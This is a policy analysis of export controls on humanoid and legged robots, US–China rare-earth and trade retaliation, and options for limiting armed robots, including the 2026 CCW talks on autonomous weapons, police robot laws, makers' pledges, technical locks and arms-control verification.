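**Precision screws** seem a more promising target for restrictions because they are hard to make, but robot makers could design around them. A planetary roller screw has small threaded rollers around a central shaft and turns a motor's rotation into a strong push in a straight line. Some humanoids use these screws in their arms and legs. Machines have to grind the threads very accurately, and companies in Europe and Japan have long experience with this work. The United States couldn't cut off the supply without help from European governments and Japan. They might also have to restrict the grinding machines, which factories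 use for many other products. Unitree already makes robots that use rotating motors at the joints instead of these screws.

Some **sensors** suit controls better than others. China leads in cheap lidar, through companies such as Hesai and RoboSense, so it hardly needs foreign supplies. Ordinary cameras and tilt sensors are in phones and cars worldwide. Controls make more sense for equipment that few civilian robots need, such as advanced thermal cameras, very accurate gyroscopes and radios that resist jamming. A seller has good reason to question a university that orders 200 jam-resistant radios for robot dogs. But China also makes such equipment, so a foreign refusal to sell may only cause a delay.

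**Software** is difficult to control once published. Anyone can copy an open model in minutes, and Chinese firms have their own models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse customers and watch for suspicious use. But a robot that depends on a server abroad is of little use in battle, because the link may fail and the server's owner can end the service.

**Open research** from American laboratories helped Unitree. Secrecy might have delayed the company, but it would also have kept the results from American engineers. Chinese universities now publish their own robotics research too. A narrow secrecy rule could still be worthwhile for clearly military work, such as keeping a gun on target while a robot walks.

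Chip controls could therefore delay the more autonomous Chinese robots by some years, but they would severely harm civilian trade. Controls on specialised military equipment would do less harm but would also be less effective. Neither would stop the PLA from putting a rifle on a robot dog, because it can already do that with parts made in China.

### China's hold over magnets

China has a stronger position in magnets than the United States has in any robot part. The electric motors in robots need powerful permanent magnets made from metals called rare earths. Georg Stieler, a robotics adviser, told Demaitre that China refines more than 90% of the world's magnet rare earths and makes more than 90% of its sintered permanent magnets, the type robot makers generally use. Without these magnets, a motor has to be larger and heavier to produce the same force, which is a serious handicap for a robot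 that has to lift its own legs.

In April 2025, after China began requiring export licences for some rare earth products, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that the rules had affected the company's Optimus humanoid robot. He said China wanted assurances that nobody would use the rare earth magnets for military purposes. China was trying to separate civilian from military robots, but it had no better way to do this than the United States has with chips.

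The FCC's ban doesn't remove this dependence, because the 65% test is based on cost and a cheap part can be essential. Suppose magnets make up 5% of the cost of a robot's components. A maker could buy every magnet from China and everything else at home, and the robot would count as American with a domestic share of 95%. China could still halt its production by refusing an export licence.

### Beijing's response

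China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures two days after the ban, according to *China warns of retaliation if US sticks with robot ban*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Stan (2026) wrote the same day in *China threatens retaliation over the US robot ban*, citing the New York Times, that China's possible levers included rare earths and Tesla's and Nvidia's access to the Chinese market.

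The measures that China announced on 5 August were milder. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) and Wu and Leung (2026), in *China announces countermeasures against Washington*, describe them:

- China will review each export to the United States of drones, key drone parts and related technology on its list of dual-use goods.
- It opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers that run foreign software.
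- It barred Compliance Testing LLC, an American company that had worked with the FCC, from doing business in China.
- It banned six other American organisations from dealing with Chinese ones, over US sanctions related to Xinjiang.
- It stopped certification bodies in the United States from carrying out follow-up factory inspections for China's product safety mark.

None of the announced measures was specifically about robots or magnets, and China was responding to more than the robot ban. In Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026), a ministry spokesperson complained about a series of American restrictions, including those on drones, routers, undersea cables and testing laboratories, and about the addition of more than 40 Chinese entities to a US forced-labour list. The ministry called its response restrained and threatened more if Washington went further.

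The drone measure could still hurt American robotics. The FCC had already barred new foreign drone models in December 2025, so American companies were trying to build their own. Chinese officials can now delay drone parts one shipment at a time, and many small motors and batteries suit both drones and robots. Beijing could still respond more strongly by cutting off magnets, but the threat is more useful to it than a cutoff, which would encourage other countries to build refineries.

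### Laboratories, prices and American makers

American laboratories and distributors have so far kept access to the Chinese models they already use. The effect on prices is still mostly unknown and will depend on how long the approved models remain competitive. At list prices, a laboratory could buy eleven Unitree G1s for $150,000, but probably only one Boston Dynamics Atlas. Losing access to new Chinese robots could therefore force a laboratory to run far fewer experiments, unless an American maker lowers its prices.

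The FCC has proposed letting importers bring in only 40 foreign robots for research and development without approval, down from 4,000, K&L Gates reports. If the limit applies to each importer, 40 would be enough for most university groups but too few for a company that wants hundreds of robots to collect training data. Schock reports that the FCC also decided in October to accept tests of electronic devices only from laboratories in the United States or partner countries, starting in December 2028. More than 82% of the applications in 2025 relied on tests in China, so makers of many products besides robots will also have to find new testing laboratories.

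American robot makers have mostly welcomed the ban. In a statement published by the FCC, Brendan Schulman, a Boston Dynamics policy executive, praised its support for the domestic industry. Evan Beard, head of the industrial robot maker Standard Bots, wrote on LinkedIn that subsidised foreign companies must not be allowed to dominate robotics as they had solar power. Both companies gain when Chinese competitors leave, but Beard's concern has some basis. A young company may never sell enough to bring its costs down if a foreign competitor with state support already sells at a price it can't match.

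Rueben Scriven of the research firm Interact Analysis thinks the ban is more likely to hold back the American humanoid industry. He told Demaitre that most Chinese humanoid makers hadn't yet entered the US market, so they lose little from the ban. Cheap Chinese robots had been introducing Americans to humanoids at shows and promotions. The ban also prevents American companies from cutting costs by building their robots abroad.

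Stieler warns that "excluding foreign products is not the same as building a competitive industrial base," and gives consumer drones as an example. The United States restricted Chinese drones for years, yet it still has no competitive mass-market maker of its own, and Skydio, its best-known candidate, left the consumer market in 2023. The precedent suggests that companies won't fill a gap in the market just because a government has created one, though it doesn't prove that a full ban would fail, because the FCC banned new foreign models only after Skydio had left.

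Conditional Approval goes a little further, because companies must promise investment in return for access. But a foreign maker will build an American factory only if the market is large enough to repay the investment, and the factory will still need motors, gears and magnets. Public money for magnet refining and actuator production would tackle that shortage directly, and every American robot maker could use the results. It would also make the country less vulnerable to the next Chinese export control, which the import ban alone does not do.

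## Can the arming and use of robots be limited?

Governments can ban armed police robots and enforce the ban in their own courts. Robot makers can make it harder for ordinary buyers to arm a robot or for strangers to hijack one. Armies are much harder to restrain. In November 2026, UN talks on autonomous weapons ended without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. Even with a treaty, outsiders would struggle to check whether an army was obeying it.

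The table gives a rough judgement of each possible control against four tests. It must be possible to define what the control forbids and to check compliance. A control on armies also needs the consent of the main military powers. Finally, the control should address a risk that legged robots raise.

| Control | Can people define it? | Can outsiders check it? | Would the main powers accept it? | Risk it addresses |
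|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Mostly | Barely | The US and Russia oppose binding rules | Robots that select people as targets in war |
| Ban on armed humanoids | Poorly | Partly | Unlikely | Armed humanoids, but not the same gun on another robot |
| National rule on human judgement | Loosely | Rarely | The US has one | Robots that select targets, in one country's forces |
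| Ban on armed police robots | Yes | Yes, where courts and the press are free | Local governments can act alone | Police violence and intimidation |
| Company pledge | Partly | Only when an armed robot appears in public | Doesn't need their consent | Casual arming by customers |
| Signed software and remote disabling | Yes | Yes, by testing a robot | Only if they hold the keys | Hijacking and theft |

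### What a treaty would cover

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which governments can add protocols on particular weapons. It has 128 parties and five protocols, the latest from 2003. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The last phrase left open whether the result would be legally binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from session to session. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

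The text also affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts weapons that can't comply. But Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes that weakened it, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Three of the changes matter for robots:

- The text now refers only to the laws of war and no longer to all international law. Human rights law governs most police work, so a treaty on this basis would probably not cover a robot at a checkpoint or a protest.
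- It no longer mentions design and development. A country might therefore be free to build and stockpile robots that it could not lawfully use.
- It no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Engineers can test some of these qualities, whereas "human control" is much harder to measure.

The definition concerns what a weapon does, so it doesn't need to mention humanoids. It covers a humanoid, drone or tracked vehicle that picks out a person and shoots without human intervention. It will also cover body plans that nobody has built yet.

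A ban based on body shape would be easy to evade. If a treaty banned armed robots with two arms and two legs, a maker could add a third leg or put the upper body on wheels. A ban on all armed legged robots would be hard to apply to machines such as Unitree's Go2-W, a robot dog with a driven wheel at the end of each leg. Negotiators would have to decide whether it walks or drives, and a manufacturer could change the classification with a small redesign. Under either ban, an army could still mount the same gun and targeting software on a tracked vehicle.

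One advantage of banning robots by shape is that inspectors and journalists can see legs in a photograph. A rule on function is harder to enforce than to write because autonomy isn't visible.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would also not cover most of the armed legged robots seen so far, because they were not autonomous weapons. A person remotely controlled the rifle-carrying robot dog in the PLA's exercise with Cambodia, and the US Marines fired their robot dog's rocket launcher remotely. A ban on arming robot dogs at all would need a much broader rule, and armies would ask why a remotely fired rifle is worse on a legged robot than on the tracked robots they already use.

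The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) has proposed the rule that best fits the dangers of legged robots. It would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limit other autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature". That category includes tanks but not apartments, which are military objectives only while fighters use them. The rule would bar an autonomous robot sent to clear a building from shooting anyone, so the robot would not have to determine whether a man with raised hands was surrendering. An army could still use a robot whose weapon is fired by a soldier, or an autonomous robot that only maps the rooms.

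Armies would look for ways around even this. They could claim, for example, that a robot aims at rifles and not at the people holding them. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has asked for a ban that would close this gap by covering autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice" (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*).

### The November 2026 conference

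The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to begin negotiating. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, a committee chair, proposed a slower timetable of 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

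*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened Schialer's proposal. Løvold works for a group that supports a treaty, but he gives a specific account of how the text changed. Russia blocked the agenda on the opening day. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still included a request for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three they were gone.

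The final text asks the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide the hardest question, whether the instrument is binding, only when the draft is finished, so the United States and Russia keep a veto at every stage. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it but spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The experts now have a deadline and a task that goes beyond discussion, although they already had a similar task under the 2023 mandate.

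Of the two main opponents, the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering and that the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the newspaper's report. Even so, the Americans had suggested taking five years to settle a mandate. Israel also opposes binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026).

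The same summary of the Guardian's report lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. China's support would be important because it makes most of the world's legged robots, but that support depends heavily on how autonomous weapons are defined. In papers for the talks in 2018 and 2022, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout a task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn and expand their own functions. If a weapon must have all five features to meet the definition, a robot with a working off switch is exempt, even if it picks its own targets. China could sign a treaty with that definition without giving up any robot it is known to be developing.

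Few countries have voted against the UN General Assembly's non-binding resolutions on lethal autonomous weapons. In 2023 Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia opposed the first one in the Assembly's disarmament committee, and China was among eight countries that abstained, Computer Weekly reported. Later counts are in *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), a report by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, and in the record of the General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

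| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Computer Weekly |
| Committee, November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Stop Killer Robots |
| Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | UN General Assembly |
| Committee, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Løvold |

The vote totals have hardly changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. The 2025 text asked the experts to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025), while the 2026 text called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The United States did not oppose the 2023 resolution or abstain, but in October 2026 it voted no, alongside Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel but not China.

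These votes overstate support for a binding treaty, because "an instrument" can also be a set of guidelines. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states at the conference that supported a binding text or were open to negotiating one. Its count of countries that support binding rules in general is higher, at 130, probably because it includes governments outside the CCW. Some governments that vote for the resolutions are reluctant to accept binding rules. The Guardian listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

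Supporters could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, where no single country could block the text. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that a treaty can take as little as 15 months. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one too.

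Such a treaty could still have some effect. Its members would stop buying the banned weapons, which would shrink the export market, and an army that used them would face more criticism. The treaty would do much less to restrain a country that feared losing a war. In 2025 the Baltic states, Finland and Poland decided to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined.

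### National rules

The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve each shot, so a commander could comply by deciding where and when to switch on a weapon that then selects its own targets.

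The directive also requires senior officials to review and approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. It exempts some human-supervised defensive systems that intercept incoming missiles or other equipment, but a humanoid built to select and shoot people would need both approvals. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress. The public seldom learns which weapons have been reviewed, so it can't judge how strict the reviewers are.

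China stated its support for human control over military AI in March 2026. The statement commits China politically, and other governments can quote it if a Chinese weapon seems to contradict it. It doesn't name an official who must approve a robot or a test the robot must pass. The PLA may have such rules internally, but it doesn't publish them. The difference between the two countries is smaller than it looks, because foreigners can't check compliance with the American directive either.

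The American and Chinese presidents discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons in the same week as the Geneva conference, according to American officials. A promise between the two countries would be easier to reach than a treaty among 128, and it might cover the most dangerous cases, such as robots that keep fighting after they lose contact with their commanders. But it would leave out Russia and Ukraine, which have the most recent experience of robots in combat.

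Rules for the police are easier to write and enforce. In July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, used a bomb disposal robot carrying an explosive charge to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead. The robot had wheels and tracks and was not sold as a weapon. A law that bans only robots with factory-fitted guns would not have applied, so a good law has to cover how officers use robots as well as which ones they buy. It also needs an exception for bomb squads, whose robots fire jets of water or special cartridges to disable explosives.

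San Francisco shows that public pressure can work. A 2021 California law requires the police to get approval from elected officials for military-style equipment, including some robots. In November 2022 the city's board of supervisors voted to let officers use robots to kill in extreme cases, but reversed the decision a week later after protests. In Massachusetts, legislators have proposed a bill to ban making, selling or using robots with weapons attached, and Boston Dynamics supports it. The armed forces and their suppliers would be exempt.

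Such laws do well on all four tests. Legislators can define an armed police robot, and councillors, journalists and courts can look at purchase records and footage. No foreign power has to agree. The laws also address a real danger, because a legged robot can follow people into their homes. But a state law generally can't stop federal officers from using armed robots on the border, and governments that want to frighten their own citizens won't pass such laws.

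### What six robot makers promised

In October 2022 six companies published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They made three main promises:

1. They would not weaponise their mobile general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, or help others to do so.
2. They would review customers' intended uses "when possible" to avoid weaponisation.
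3. They would explore technical features that could reduce the risk.

The companies said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and uphold their laws. They set up no inspections or penalties. Ghost Robotics, whose robot dog had carried another company's rifle at an American military trade show in 2021, didn't sign.

Armed Unitree robots appeared within a year, first with the US Marines and later with the PLA. In 2024, an American company, Throwflame, also began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower on its back for $9,420. The robot looked like a Unitree Go2.

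None of these cases proves that Unitree broke its first promise, because nobody has shown that it supplied a weapon, a mount or engineering help. The letter covers what the makers do and support, so a signatory can keep its promise even if its customers arm hundreds of robots.

The second promise looks weaker. North University of China recorded its Unitree purchase for weapons research in December 2022, two months after the letter. If Unitree sold the robots directly and asked what they were for, either the university gave a false answer or Unitree was told about the weapons research and sold them anyway. If a distributor made the sale, Unitree's checks didn't cover the final buyer. The words "when possible" make it hard to say which of these would break the pledge.

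Unitree could give outsiders more reason to trust it by publishing how many orders it refuses and by cutting off updates and spare parts to customers who arm its robots. Chinese secrecy rules may prevent it from discussing the PLA, but they wouldn't stop it from acting against an American reseller. The pledge is useful to signatories that enforce it, because an engineer can quote it when a sales manager wants an exception. But a company can abandon the pledge as soon as military customers become more valuable than its reputation.

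### Locks, checks and serial numbers

Companies and regulators can also build limits into a robot or place them on its sale. The table lists six measures and how a state or a skilled owner would defeat them.

| Measure | How it works | How to defeat it | Where it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The maker asks who is buying and why | Buy through a university or a front company | Against criminals and careless resellers |
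| Resale terms | The contract forbids arming the robot or selling it to an army | Resell abroad, where the maker can't easily sue | Against companies with a reputation or assets to lose |
| Signed software | The robot runs only code that carries the maker's digital signature | Replace the control computer, or force the maker to sign | Against hijackers |
| Remote disabling | The maker or owner sends a command that stops the robot | Cut the robot off from the network | Against thieves |
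| Unique identifiers | Each robot and its main parts carry a serial number | Remove or copy the numbers | Tracing a diverted or captured robot |
| Incident reporting | Owners must report injuries, hijackings and misuse | Keep the incident secret | Finding faults in civilian and police robots |

Customer checks and resale terms depend on the first buyer's honesty. DJI suspended its business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, yet both armies kept flying its drones because soldiers and volunteers could buy them in shops elsewhere. Robot dogs are almost as easy to ship as drones. Makers could check large orders much more carefully than small ones, since a laboratory that wants two robots is a small risk. A laboratory that wants 200 should be able to explain what they are for.

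Signed software protects strongly against one kind of attack, in which someone gets in over Bluetooth and installs a program that survives a restart and spreads to other robots. The maker signs each update with a secret key, and the robot uses a matching public key to confirm that nobody has changed the code. The robot will therefore reject the attacker's program unless the checking software has a flaw.

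But signed software does little to prevent arming. A soldier can strap a rifle to a robot dog's back and pull the trigger with a separate radio, without involving the robot's own computer. For automatic aiming, an engineer can add a small computer with a camera to turn the robot through its ordinary controls. Makers could program a robot to stop when it detects recoil, but a stumble or a dropped load may produce similar sensor readings, and an owner could mount the weapon on springs to dampen the recoil. Stricter locks would also annoy the universities that buy Unitree's robots, whose researchers want to change the software.

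Remote disabling has worked on other machines. In 2022 Russian troops took John Deere farm machinery from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol and moved some of it to Chechnya, where the thieves found it had been locked remotely. A police force or a rental company could lock a stolen humanoid in the same way.

An army would avoid robots that their maker can shut down remotely, or would remove the shutdown switch. In many cases, disconnecting a robot from the internet is enough to disable the switch. Security researchers already recommend disconnecting robots to protect them from hackers, so owners who follow this advice may also prevent the maker from shutting their robots down.

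Deciding who should control a remote off switch is harder still. American agencies justified the import ban partly by the fear that a foreign government could take over robots in the United States. A Chinese maker that could disable every armed copy of its robot could also stop American warehouse robots in a crisis, on its own initiative or on Beijing's orders. Buyers would therefore see the disabling command as a danger, even if the maker added it for safety. The command would also be worth stealing, since one key might stop a whole fleet.

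Giving the owner the key removes the fear of foreign control, but it doesn't help when the owner misuses the robot. A better arrangement for civilian robots would split the authority, for example by requiring both the maker and a court or regulator in the buyer's country to sign any stop command. Splitting authority over software updates the same way would make it harder for one official or hacker to redirect thousands of police robots. Neither arrangement would work if the government controls both signatories.

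Serial numbers are a modest measure that could help show how militaries obtain commercial robots. Nobody outside China knows how the PLA got the Unitree robots in its exercises. If investigators could read the serial numbers on a captured or abandoned robot, Unitree could match them to a sale and identify the first buyer. The number should be on several parts, including the motors, because a single label is easy to peel off. The United States already requires most drones to broadcast an identification signal in flight, but a soldier would switch it off.

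Incident reporting would help most with police and commercial robots, because armies will keep many of their accidents secret. A hospital that reports a robot's fall or hijacking warns every other owner of the same model and leaves the maker less excuse not to fix the flaw. Governments could require their police to report every time a robot injures someone or carries a weapon, which would give legislators a record for judging how police use robots.

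### Could inspectors verify a limit on armies?

It is hard even to establish whether anyone has used an autonomous weapon, because the wreck of a drone seldom shows whether a person chose its last target. At a press conference in August 2026, the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm any use, Swissinfo reported. Activists say that drones able to strike by themselves have already appeared in a few conflicts.

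Arms control has been easier with weapons that inspectors could see and count. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. They destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991 while each other's inspectors watched. Inspectors also monitored one missile factory in each country from outside. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that closely resembled part of a banned one, so the Americans installed an X-ray machine at the gate to tell them apart.

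Counting robots in this way would be far more difficult. China alone has more than 200 humanoid makers, and the number of humanoids shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026 was over 14 times the number of missiles the two superpowers destroyed. Almost all of these robots are civilian, but an army can arm one in an afternoon. A count would be more meaningful if it covered only military units and was based on things that civilians don't need, such as weapon mounts, armoured batteries and soldiers trained to operate the robots.

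Inspectors could check software instead. An army would declare an approved version, and the inspectors would compare a digital fingerprint of each robot's code with it. They wouldn't need to see every robot. Suppose an army has 1,000 robots and secretly puts forbidden targeting software on 50. Inspectors who check 45 at random would find at least one of them with a probability of about:

1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 90%

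The army could defeat the inspection by loading the forbidden software after the inspectors left, which takes minutes. It might also build a robot that reports a false fingerprint. No army wants to show a rival its targeting code, since the rival would learn how to fool it. Even if inspectors saw the real software, they might learn little about how the robot would behave, because nobody can reliably predict from its code what a large neural network will do.

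Observers at an exercise could learn some things they couldn't learn from the software, such as whether each robot had an operator. They could also ask the army to cut the radio link and watch whether the robot kept choosing targets. But the army would choose which robots to show and could turn off an autonomous mode for the day. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running.

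The missile treaty ended in a dispute over a missile's range. The United States withdrew in 2019, saying, based on intelligence about test flights, that a new Russian missile could fly farther than 500 km. Russia denied it and displayed the missile's launcher and container, but inspectors can't determine range by looking at those. Autonomy is harder to verify than range because a software update can add or remove it.

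In a war, captured robots would probably provide the best evidence. If a robot keeps a protected record of each shot and who approved it, an enemy or an international investigator who recovers it intact may be able to tell whether a person made the decision to fire. Governments could agree to require such records without giving up any weapon, and their own commanders would find them useful after an accident. An army trying to hide what its robots did could turn the recording off. The missing record would give investigators a reason to question the commander, though it would not prove a violation.
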